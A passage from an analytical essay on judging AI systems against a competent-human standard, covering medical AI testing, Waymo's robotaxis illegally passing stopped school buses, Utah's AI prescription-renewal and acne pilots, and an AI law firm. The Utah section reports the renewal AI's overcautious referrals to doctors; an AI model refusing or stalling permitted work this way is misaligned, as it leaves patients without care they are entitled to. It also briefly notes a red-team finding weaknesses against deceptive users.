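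This is a useful correction for a hospital deciding which cases a doctor should review. The swap test still has value, because in the bleeding study it used actual decisions to admit patients or send them home, and the swaps that increased errors were ones where the doctors' choices had mattered.

### Finding weak groups that nobody has listed

The list of kinds will be incomplete, but testers can also let the data suggest new ones. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, start by dividing cases into groups within which a chosen family of algorithms can barely predict the outcome. Formally, a set of cases S qualifies if, for every algorithm f in the family:

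|Cov(f(X), Y | X ∈ S)| ≤ α

X is the information the algorithm receives, Y is the true outcome, and α is a small number. Cov is covariance, which measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. Within such a group, the algorithm's predictions are of almost no help in identifying who is ill. The next step is to check whether a doctor's judgements help. If they do, the doctor can improve on the algorithm for that group. A new patient's data are enough to determine whether the patient belongs to it.

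In one X-ray task, the algorithms were more accurate than the radiologists on average, but human judgement improved the predictions for a group containing nearly 30 per cent of patients. Human judgement also helped in cases where several algorithms agreed, so it is risky to treat agreement between AI systems as a check. But a group found this way has no medical name and may be a mixture of several problems, so someone still has to examine the patients in it and work out what they have in common.

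van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, show what such an examination can find. Fourteen radiologists studied 15 cancers that an AI had missed and 11 that human readers had missed. The AI's missed cancers were smaller, with a median size of 9 millimetres against 21. The radiologists often disagreed when they described the images, and few other differences were clear.

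The AI may therefore be weak on small tumours, which testers could check with a larger sample. But a cancer counted as missed by the AI if at least one of several radiologists had caught it, so the average radiologist might also miss some of the 15. To find blind spots, the researchers would need to select cancers that the AI missed and most of the radiologists caught.

### Silent trials, incident reports and updates

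A test built from old records can omit what makes real work difficult. *AI as an intervention* describes the silent trial, in which the AI runs in the background on current cases and nobody acts on its answers. Staff treat patients as usual, so the AI's mistakes pose no risk to them, and researchers compare the results later. The cases arrive in their natural mix, with the usual gaps in the records.

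Silent trials have practical limits. A clinic that sees 100 patients a day, one of them an emergency, needs 300 days to collect 300 emergencies. The right answers can also arrive late, as they did for the 2,464 English women with cancer whom neither reader recalled. Sometimes the answers depend on what doctors decided to do. *The silent trial* describes an AI that looks for blocked kidneys on ultrasound. The researchers counted a blockage as real if the patient had surgery, but surgeons' judgement and patients' wishes both affect who has an operation, so the AI could be marked wrong for disagreeing with a doubtful decision.

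A chatbot is harder to test silently because it has to ask its own questions. If it only reads the transcript of a doctor's interview, it benefits from the questions she thought of. To test the whole task, researchers could withhold the chatbot's advice but have patients talk to it before they see the doctor.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how ScreenTrustCAD went further than a silent trial. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, but a high AI score sent the case to a panel even if neither radiologist was worried. The radiologists' readings stayed independent of the AI, and patients could still benefit from its findings.

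Once an AI is in use, incident reports can reveal kinds of failure that nobody thought to test, but they are a poor guide to how often a failure happens because many incidents go unnoticed or unreported. Drug regulators face the same problem and advise companies not to calculate the frequency of a side effect from voluntary reports, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. After a report, testers should add that kind of case to their list, collect more examples and measure the failure rate. They should also audit a random sample of cases that produced no complaint, since a patient whom the AI wrongly reassured may never connect her later illness with its advice.

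Testers have to repeat their tests when the developer updates the system, because a better model can fail where its predecessor succeeded. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a mammography AI. The older version gave its highest risk score to 87.1 per cent of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5 per cent. For interval cancers, which were found between screenings, the share fell from 45.0 to 44.5 per cent.

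This result is encouraging for the subset test because the new version improved on the cancers that radiologists had been able to find. But the percentages could still hide cancers that the old version scored highly and the new one did not. A paired table of the two versions' scores would show them. The testers should also include new cases, because the developer may have used the old ones to improve the system.

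### What testing cannot prove

An AI fails the subset test if it has one confirmed blind spot, but no number of successes can prove that it would pass on kinds of cases that nobody tested. For example, handling three hundred emergencies without error is no evidence that it can handle implausible laboratory results.

Sifakis explains that engineers can test some systems, such as an aircraft's flight controller, more thoroughly than neural networks because they have a mathematical model of how the system works. They can use the model to reason about situations they have never tried and to choose tests that cover the system's behaviour, which is called white-box testing. He argues that testers can currently do only black-box testing on neural networks. They can give the network inputs and look at its outputs, but they have no usable model of how one leads to the other. Researchers can compute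 every step inside a network, but the result is too complicated to reason about.

Black-box testers therefore need another way to judge whether they have covered enough. Software engineers can measure the share of a program's lines that their tests have run. Sifakis knows of no equivalent for natural language, where nobody can list the possible questions or say precisely which answers are correct. He concludes that rigorous testing of language models is almost impossible. Testers can't make up for this by simply running more tests. His example is a system that must fail less than once in 100 million hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years.

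His argument rules out proof, but it applies to doctors too, since nobody has a usable model of a doctor's brain. Regulators license doctors on incomplete evidence and could do the same for an AI. They can also estimate an upper limit on the risk from kinds of case that nobody has listed. If 3,000 randomly chosen cases from a silent trial include no serious failure outside the listed kinds, then the unlisted kinds together probably cause one in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases. Regulators therefore need a random sample as well as the rare cases they have sought out, and they need a new random sample whenever the AI starts to serve different clients.

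## Driverless taxis that crash less than people but pass stopped school buses

Governments have begun to write a competent-human standard into law for AI that drives cars, and such AI has a long public record of acting alone. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several US cities, and they crash much less often than human drivers do. But since 2025 they have repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped to let children on or off, which is illegal in every US state. Whether these taxis are as good as a competent driver depends on whether a regulator judges their driving as a whole or in each kind of situation.

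### The competent and careful driver in law

In June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle rules approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. One is UN Regulation No. 185, and the other is a parallel global technical regulation for countries with other approval systems, such as the United States. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a British government consultation, quotes the main requirement of No. 185, that the system must be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". The United Nations (2026) sent No. 185 to the participating countries on 30 July, and it will be considered adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

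To show that a car meets the standard, its manufacturer makes a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. For the global version, *ADS* (2026), from the UN commission that hosts the forum (UNECE), lists evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads, followed by monitoring once the cars are in use. According to session reports in UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on these safeguards than on strict tests with pass marks. In May, Britain proposed guidance under which each manufacturer would explain how it applies the idea of a competent and careful driver, either by comparison with a reference driver or through a set of behaviours. A "level of safety" could therefore mean a crash rate or a way of driving, and manufacturers have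 some room to choose.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims to ensure that self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that roads in Great Britain are safer with them than without them. The second aim is a form of the overall test. The first could also be read that way, but the government proposes to apply it by judging how the vehicles behave, which brings it closer to the competent-practitioner view.

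The official bodies that review British law had suggested three possible standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and the average driver. The June consultation rejects the average-driver standard as too low, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or careless. It also rejects anything higher than "careful and competent", on the grounds that nobody has defined or measured such a standard and that extra requirements would delay cars that could save lives.

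"Careful and competent" is no easier to measure as an outcome, so the draft turns it into ten principles, most of which cover behaviour an examiner can observe. The car should obey traffic law, anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather, interact safely with the people most at risk, and drive itself only within the limits of its design. The agency that runs Britain's driving tests has helped adapt its examiners' assessment framework for automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more demanding benchmark, a driver good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

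The consultation considered a numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but left it out. British trials are too small to produce statistically significant results, police collision records are unreliable in some regions, and collision figures arrive only after the government has had to decide. The government expects road safety as a whole to improve if each car behaves like a careful and competent driver. Waymo's record shows that a fleet can crash less than human drivers and still pass stopped school buses.

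### Fifty million miles

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, compared Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers in the same places from 2021 to 2024. The raw records are hard to compare because people fail to report about half of all crashes, while self-driving companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage. The researchers removed duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes, which left 736. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported about 22 per cent of these to the police, and 64 of those involved Waymo cars driving without a human supervisor.

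The cars had covered about 50 million driverless miles. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), their crash rate was 68 per cent below that of human drivers. This implies that people would have had about 200 such crashes over the same distance.

| City | Waymo's crash rate compared with human drivers' |
|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower |
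| San Francisco | 35% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher |
| All four | 68% lower |

Waymo began limited operation in Austin only in 2024, and the sample there is too small to show whether its cars were better or worse than people. The overall result is much firmer, because even if the researchers had wrongly left out one reportable crash for every two they counted, Waymo's total would be 96, still less than half of 200. The rate of crashes with injuries was 81 per cent lower.

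This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars were safer than the average driver, but Britain rejected the average driver as a benchmark. Waymo also compares its cars with an average human driver when it reports 92 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries. Some of the advantage must come from avoiding crashes caused by drinking or looking at a phone. Careful drivers avoid those crashes too, so Waymo's lead over them would probably be smaller. The IIHS data also end in 2024, and the trouble with school buses began with software that Waymo released in August 2025.

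### A fault that survived its repair

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and down its other side. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, learned of this from the media and opened an investigation in October (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). It thought earlier incidents of the same sort were likely, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

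Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its cars to keep out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. After the August release changed how the software predicts what other road users will do, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly register that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the way. Waymo's engineers identified the problem in October, and the company updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November.

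In a letter of 20 November, the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) counted 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. Five had come after 5 November, when Waymo told the district that updates were in place. Some of those five cars may not have received the update yet, since Waymo took until 17 November to finish updating its cars. In one case, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

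The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused. In December it recalled 3,067 vehicles, but the only remedy was the November update. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed the update had already made its cars better than human drivers at stopping for buses.

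Early that month, the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for four hours of tests. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports two or three more violations after that. By mid-January the district's total was 24, an increase of five in about eight weeks that included the winter holidays. If schools were open for five of those weeks, the old rate would have produced seven or eight violations, so the apparent improvement could easily be luck.

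#### The assistant who answered "No"

On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo car approached a school bus in Austin that was picking up students. The car was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus. The software sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed, and the assistant answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus, and so did the vehicle behind it. Nobody was hurt. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, counts six vehicles that passed the bus in all.

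In this incident the software handled the case correctly until a human overruled it, so supervisors can introduce errors. The failure still counts against Waymo, because the whole service, including its remote staff, affects passengers and children crossing the road. The five other vehicles show that people also break this rule, but the video is little evidence of how often drivers usually stop for school buses, so we can't conclude that an average competent driver would break it.

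#### What federal investigators have found since

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the repair was adequate. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA has not yet found that the repair failed, and it has kept the total number of incidents confidential. Waymo replied that it had improved its cars further and had received no citations since March, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports. That would be an improvement over 1.5 violations a week, but a citation requires someone to have recorded the offence. All 519 of Austin's school buses have cameras, while the reports in Atlanta depended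 on bystanders.

Waymo may have corrected the fault it described and left others in place. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, objects that Waymo's explanation covers only cars that stop and then move off, but many of the videos show cars that never visibly slowed down. He suspects that the company is struggling with rare situations that have their own rules.

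### Are people worse at stopping for buses?

Waymo has said several times that its cars do better than people around school buses. In January its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, wrote that they safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses a week and that their safety is "superior to human drivers" (Education Week, 2026). Waymo's recall report mentions that its safety board looked at how often people pass buses illegally, but gives no figures.

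Koopman drew the opposite conclusion from Austin's numbers. Waymo had 24 violations with 200 cars, or 12 per 100 cars. The district had issued more than 7,000 violations to all vehicles. He estimates that rate at around 1 per 100 cars, based on roughly 700,000 people in the area and about two cars per household. In a second post, *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, he calls Waymo's record "perhaps 10x worse".

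A per-car comparison is unfair to robotaxis, though, because they work all day. NHTSA's October 2025 figures of two million miles a week and an estimated 2,000 vehicles come to about 1,000 miles a week per car, perhaps four times what a private car covers. Per mile, Koopman's ratio of 12 to 1 falls to about 3 to 1. But the 7,000 violations seem to cover a full year, while Waymo's 24 occurred in about four months of school. Adjusting for that raises the ratio to between 7 and 8 to 1. The estimate is rough, and a taxi may meet more or fewer buses per mile than a commuter does. Still, the estimate does not support Waymo's claim for the period before mid-January.

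The right comparison is the share of encounters with a stopped school bus in which each kind of driver fails to stop. Waymo knows how many encounters its cars have had and could publish that number with the number of failures. The human rate would take more work to find, because Austin's cameras catch the drivers who pass a bus, but someone would have to count those who stop. The rate must be fairly low, because with about 180 school days a year, 7,000 violations mean that a typical Austin bus, which makes many stops each day, is passed illegally about once every 13 days.

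Waymo may mean something different by safety. FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas* reports the company's claim that its cars proceeded cautiously when no one was present, and the recall report stresses that their sensors could still detect people. A car that passes a bus slowly after scanning the road may well be less dangerous than a driver who never noticed the bus. But the case of the student still in the road doesn't fit Waymo's account. The absence of collisions doesn't prove much either. By the rule of three, 24 passes without a collision are compatible with a risk as high as one in eight per pass. The true risk is surely far lower, but 24 passes are too few to establish how much lower.

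### Whether Waymo should have stopped near schools

Koopman wants a robotaxi to be at least as safe in any specific situation as a careful and competent human driver would be. Waymo's cars failed this version of the competent-practitioner standard in the autumn of 2025 by passing stopped school buses. The rule against passing them is simple, most drivers obey it, and the situation is easy to define in advance. Koopman would have removed stopped school buses from the cars' permitted scope (their "operational design domain") until Waymo had solved the problem, which wouldn't have required banning all robotaxis. Waymo could have paused service at pick-up times, avoided the bus routes, which the district publishes, or put a human driver in each car that went near them.

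The same standard would also determine when the cars could return. To show that they fail at fewer than one in 1,000 stopped buses, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters in a row without a violation. Four hours in a car park could not replace those encounters. If its cars really meet thousands of buses a week across the country, Waymo could have recorded enough within weeks, with drivers on board to brake.

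Someone who cares about total harm would ask how much harm a suspension would cause. A reader commenting on Koopman's second post asked whether it was worth accepting worse performance in a few rare situations from cars that are much safer overall. The district's proposed suspension hours cover about a quarter of the week during term. If Waymo's 200 Austin cars each drive 1,000 miles a week, spread evenly, a suspension would remove nearly 50,000 robotaxi miles a week. At the crash rates in the IIHS study, having people drive those miles instead would cause about one extra reportable crash every seven or eight weeks. Without a suspension, the robotaxis would illegally pass about eleven school buses in the same period, at the autumn rate.

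Most reportable crashes are minor, so hitting a child is much worse than a typical one. If we count it as 20 times as bad, the suspension does more good than harm as long as more than about one in 220 illegal passes would result in a struck child. Nobody knows whether the risk was that high. The calculation also uses the safety benefit found in other cities, although IIHS found no advantage in Austin. On the overall view, the best choice was probably to keep the taxis running but route them away from buses, which would remove most of the danger and keep most of the benefit.

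A regulator who required robotaxis to have 50 per cent fewer crashes than people would have let Waymo continue, since its cars had 68 per cent fewer. Even a larger margin would not have revealed the problem, because passing a school bus without hitting anyone doesn't count as a crash. Correlated errors, one of the better reasons for wanting a margin, are a much more relevant concern here, since a single software release put the same fault into about 3,000 cars. Trying the release near school buses in one city before installing it everywhere would have protected children better than a higher required score. The episode also weakens the case for relying on past miles at all. Koopman points out that most of Waymo's experience came from earlier versions of its software, and according to the recall report, this fault appeared only with the new one.

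A remote assistant in Michigan who answers one question about a camera image has little of a driver's knowledge of the scene or responsibility for what happens. Those who want a responsible professional in charge might still take the incident of 12 January as a reason for better remote assistants. But Waymo's managers were the people who could have stopped the cars, and they decided to go on. A human driver who passed a stopped school bus in Austin faced a $300 fine, and about 98 per cent of those who received one citation in the autumn term did not get a second. Koopman suggests penalty points for a whole fleet, which would force it to stop or avoid certain situations after repeated violations. The points should depend on distance or encounters, because a large fleet drives more in a week than a person does in years, and a threshold based only on the number of offences would be unfair to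 it.

Waymo has restricted its cars' operation because of other faults. According to NHTSA (2026), it did this after finding that the cars could enter closed construction zones on freeways and keep driving at speed, and it worked on a repair in the meantime. Weaver (2026), in *Waymo temporarily suspends driverless freeway rides in all markets*, reports that the company suspended freeway trips everywhere in November after two traffic incidents led California's regulators to step in. Austin's school district did not have the regulators' power. It could issue tickets, lend its buses for tests and ask Waymo to stop operating during school hours, but Waymo refused that request.

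## Permission limited to a single task, from eye screening to debt claims

Keeping robotaxis away from stopped school buses would have removed one situation from a broad permission. Medical and legal regulators have mostly started by permitting an AI to do a single task. They then only have to decide whether the system is good enough at that task, such as spotting one eye disease, rather than whether it is as good as a doctor or a lawyer.

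### One disease and a fixed threshold

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system it allowed to give a screening result without a specialist interpreting the image. The system looks for diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the blood vessels at the back of the eye and can cause blindness. Staff in an ordinary clinic photograph both eyes, and the software returns a recommendation either to refer the patient to an eye doctor or to repeat the screening in 12 months.

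Michael Abràmoff, the company's founder, and his colleagues published the trial in npj Digital Medicine in 2018. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites and could fully analyse the results of 819. Sensitivity is the share of people with more than mild disease whom the system flagged, and specificity is the share of the rest whom it cleared.

| Measure | Preset threshold | Result | 95 per cent confidence interval |
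|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

Both results were above the thresholds, but the interval for sensitivity extends below 85 per cent, so the true figure could be under the threshold. The thresholds were fixed numbers, and no eye doctor examined the same patients. The trial therefore can't show whether an average eye doctor would have caught the 13 per cent of cases that the system missed, and the subset test depends on that comparison.

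The trial is much better evidence of how often the system was right. A specialist reading centre in Wisconsin decided which patients had the disease, using wider photographs and scans of the retina's layers that the AI never received. Its graders could therefore detect mistakes that the AI made because it lacked those images.

The FDA also limited who could use the system. It excluded pregnant patients, people with symptoms such as persistent blurred vision, and people already diagnosed with severe retinopathy, and it warned that the system detects no other eye disease. An eye doctor looking for retinopathy may also find glaucoma or a tumour, while a patient told to come back in a year after an IDx-DR screening may conclude that her eyes are healthy. If she has glaucoma, missing it doesn't count as an error in the trial, because the task was only to detect retinopathy. For a patient who would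 otherwise have seen an eye doctor, the narrow permission therefore creates a risk that the trial doesn't measure. But about half of Americans with diabetes were not seeing an eye doctor every year, and for them the system provides an additional examination.

### Renewing nearly 200 medicines

Doctronic's AI in Utah also has a single task, renewing prescriptions, but that task is much more varied because it covers about 190 medicines. The patient photographs her pill bottle or its label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national database of dispensed medicines, and asks about side effects, other drugs and changes in her health. It then either renews the prescription or passes the request to a doctor.

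Doctronic's proposal, attached to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), cites the company's own study of 500 urgent-care consultations. The AI's treatment plan matched the doctor's in 99.2 per cent of them, and its leading diagnosis matched in 81 per cent. These patients had new complaints, so the study is little evidence of how well the AI can judge whether someone should stay on a medicine she has taken for years. The agreement names several benchmarks for the first phase but gives no pass mark for any of them. One benchmark is the share of requests that the AI approves, and a system could score well on it by approving requests it should refuse.

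In the first five months of the pilot, the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and sent the other 28 per cent to a doctor, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Doctors thought 31 per cent of those referrals were overly cautious. The state called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said it was in no hurry to reduce it. Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That would help patients waiting for tablets, but each adjustment could let through some cases that the AI was right to refer.

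#### How 91 per cent became 97

When the AI recommended renewal, the first doctor agreed 91 per cent of the time and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, in the other 9 per cent. A second doctor then reviewed those cases and accepted about two-thirds of them. The 97 per cent that Doctronic reports is the share of renewals that at least one doctor accepted. No second doctor checked the renewals that the first had approved, so the second review could only raise the figure.

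The second doctor shared about a third of the first doctor's doubts. If those doubts had been arbitrary, the second doctor would probably have shared only about 9 per cent of them, the rate at which doctors doubted renewals in general. Many of the doubts therefore seem to have had a real basis, unless knowing that a colleague had hesitated influenced the second doctor.

State officials told the licensing board that doctors agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other, according to slides in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*. This suggests that the AI's judgements are within the normal range of professional opinion. But all the doctors who produced the five-month results worked for Doctronic, and they judged whether renewal was appropriate using information the AI had gathered.

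### What neither the AI nor the reviewer sees

Suppose a hospital stopped a woman's blood pressure medicine last month because her kidneys were failing. Her old prescription still looks active in the pharmacy data, and she has misunderstood the hospital's instructions. The AI recommends renewal, and the reviewing doctor, who sees the same data and answers, agrees. If one renewal in 100 had a hidden problem like this, the doctors would approve two or three such renewals among the first 250, and the agreement rate would not fall.

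The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy examined this gap in its May memorandum. A full health record may contain things that a record of dispensed medicines doesn't:

- blood tests showing that the kidneys or liver are getting worse;
- blood pressure readings that have become too low on the current dose;
- a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder in someone taking an antidepressant;
- a recent pregnancy;
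- a reaction after a single dose;
- a note that a hospital or specialist stopped the medicine.

A doctor who sees the patient may also notice swollen ankles, a common side effect of the blood pressure drug amlodipine, which is on Doctronic's list. The AI asks about side effects, but a patient who thinks her shoes caused the swelling may not mention it.

The office replied that ordinary renewals often lack this information too. Covering doctors work through queues of requests, giving each little review, and telehealth companies renew medicines for people whose earlier records they can't see. In Utah, a pharmacist may give an emergency refill without asking the prescriber. This is a fair argument against comparing the AI with an ideal doctor. However, the memorandum concedes that emergency doctors can examine their patients, that local pharmacists may remember theirs, and that missing information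 matters most in long-term illness, which Doctronic's patients have. Even a hurried covering doctor can usually open the chart when a request looks odd.

The office considered requiring patients to give access to their health records or have a free video appointment, but decided that Doctronic should only recommend these steps and record why patients decline. About 22 per cent of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider, and a strict requirement might have prevented many of them from using the service. One of the office's reasons was that the drug list already excluded medicines needing routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the same memorandum proposed requiring current laboratory values before the AI renews the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and a blood test for patients taking the diuretic chlorthalidone.

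The state could use the records of patients who consent to run a better test than agreement. A doctor could decide whether to renew after reading the full record, without seeing the AI's answer, and the state could compare that decision with the AI's. The grader would then have more information than the system, as with IDx-DR. The results might not apply to patients who decline, since some of them have no earlier records to retrieve.

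### Objections and outside checks

Alan Smith, who heads the licensing board, told Perrone that the state had given the board's members no say in the pilot. The state had told the board in April that its role was advisory, but the Utah Department of Commerce invited it to review the pilot's data and comment on future proposals. The board and the state have since set up a joint working group.

Public Citizen (2026), a US consumer group, backed the board's call for a suspension. It argued that pressure to work quickly could lead doctors to approve the AI's recommendations without properly reviewing them, and it wanted records of how often doctors override the AI. These records would help, but a low override rate could mean either that the AI is good or that the reviewers are inattentive. A hospital could tell the difference by planting wrong recommendations among the real ones and checking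 whether doctors catch them.

The criticism has changed the pilot. After members of the medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns about particular drugs, the state removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and proposed that the AI ask about bleeding before it renews a blood thinner. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the whole pilot could originally advance after 250 prescriptions, but the state now requires 250 in each group of medicines. Fewer than 600 renewals had gone through by September, so at most two groups could have reached 250.

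The groups may still be too broad. If they follow the classes in the agreement's drug list, one group includes both cholesterol tablets and furosemide, a diuretic that can dangerously disturb the salts in the blood. Two hundred and fifty clean renewals in that group might include very few for furosemide.

Outside checks have begun but have produced little evidence of benefit. One outside team tried to make the system misbehave and found possible weaknesses when users set out to deceive it. The state judged that its safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely, and it has started an independent evaluation of the reported data. Utah News Dispatch reports in *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) that the state signed contracts in October with University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and others to test AI tools and report back. Hughes (2026) reports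 in *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap* that Brian Anderson, who leads the Coalition for Health AI, considers proving that such tools work the industry's biggest obstacle, ahead of policy.

### Acne prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah let Nolla Health's AI start new treatments, which Doctronic's may not do. Adults with mild or moderate acne send photographs of their faces and answer set questions, and the AI chooses from approved topical treatments. It may not prescribe tablets, and it must stop if the patient is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the service starts at $4.99 a month. It also reports that a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly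 sample.

If the first 100 cases contain no serious failure, the rule of three puts the upper bound on the failure rate at about 3 per cent. After 500 cases without one, the bound is about 0.6 per cent. An AI that seriously mistreated one patient in 200 would have a 61 per cent chance of completing the first 100 cases without a serious failure, but only an 8 per cent chance of completing all 500 without one.

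These bounds assume that the reviewers catch every failure. If they catch only half, the bounds double to about 6 and 1.2 per cent. A rate of 1.2 per cent may be acceptable for an acne cream, since most mistakes would cause sore skin or a wasted month, but it would be far too high for a drug that can cause fatal bleeding.

The state's rules don't require a clean record in this sense. The office's published answers list two requirements for leaving the first stage: at least 95 per cent agreement with doctors, and no missed condition that should have made the AI stop. They also mention two independent doctors approving each early prescription. Under the same agreement requirement, Doctronic would have failed if only the first doctor's approval counted (91 per cent) and passed if either doctor's approval counted (97 per cent). A regulator that sets an agreement threshold therefore also has to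 specify how to count disagreements.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports the company Nolla's claim that, before the pilot, clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of its recommendations in real cases. Agreement about which cream to use doesn't show how the AI handles patients who shouldn't be using the service.

Limiting an AI to acne removes many possible blind spots, because it never has to recognise a heart attack. But someone still has to decide whether a patient has ordinary acne. Rosacea can look similar, and spots that come with irregular periods may be a sign of a hormonal disorder. If 2 per cent of patients have a condition that only resembles acne, the first 500 will include about ten of them. An AI that handled all ten correctly could still fail in one such case out of four over the long run. The automatic stops also depend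 on what patients know, and a woman who hasn't yet realised that she is pregnant will answer a question about pregnancy wrongly. A doctor would get the same answer, so that failure isn't a blind spot. Missing a suspicious mole in the photograph might be one, because a dermatologist who was asked only about spots would probably mention it.

### Small debts in England

In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law, the first firm it had approved to provide legal services through AI. The system helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. It drafts reminders and formal letters, prepares the court claim and guides the client through the small claims process as far as the trial.

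The SRA approved a firm and the way it works, and published no accuracy score that the software had to reach. It asked how the firm would check the quality of its work, protect confidential information, avoid conflicts of interest and deal with invented facts. The AI may not propose case law, and it needs the client's approval before each step. Philip Young, the firm's co-founder and a former commercial litigator, was checking all the AI's output at launch and expected to move to checking only samples later.

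The ban on case law prevents a well-known error of language models, which have repeatedly cited judgments that don't exist, but it also limits the system's help when a claim turns on a disputed point of law. A more common danger is that a seemingly simple claim has a problem the system misses. An invoice may name the wrong company, the customer may have a valid complaint about faulty goods, or the debtor may be about to go bankrupt. A competent solicitor would check for these problems before sending a claim to court. The client's approval is a weak safeguard, because a shopkeeper who needs legal help may not know what is missing. But winners of small claims can rarely recover a lawyer's fees, so many creditors would otherwise have no solicitor.

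If something goes wrong, named solicitors are accountable to the SRA, and the firm must carry insurance like any other law firm. Responsibility in Utah is less clear. The state's published answers describe a licensed doctor whose name is on every prescription and whose professional standards are "untouched". But Doctronic's exemption from the rules on unprofessional conduct also covers a doctor who relies on the AI and is only the named prescriber, so the licensing board may have no grounds to discipline that doctor. Patients can still sue. Doctronic's terms of service had stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and in May the state proposed deleting the clause. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which covers Nolla, also preserves legal remedies for patients whom the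 AI physically harms.

### Licensing an AI as a clinician

Utah's agreements are temporary, and several groups have proposed permanent arrangements modelled on how clinicians are licensed. Bressman and his colleagues have the most developed plan, which calls for examinations, supervised practice and yearly retesting. Utah officials have shown their licensing board a similar model, in which the FDA would evaluate an AI's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the licensing division would enforce the rules afterwards. They also asked the board to consider keeping AI permanently under a collaborating doctor, or requiring evidence from structured trials. Legislators in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services.

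A doctor's licence covers a wide role because the board expects her to recognise what she can't do and refer those patients elsewhere. The proposals for AI don't assume that it will do this, and Bressman's plan would list the permitted functions and patients. Such a licence is a single-task permission with standard tests and a disciplinary system added. The yearly tests would improve on a one-off approval, since an update can bring back old errors. Discipline may be harder to apply, because suspending an AI stops every copy at once, whereas a suspended doctor's patients can go to her colleagues. A board might hesitate to suspend an AI that 50,000 people rely on for their medication.

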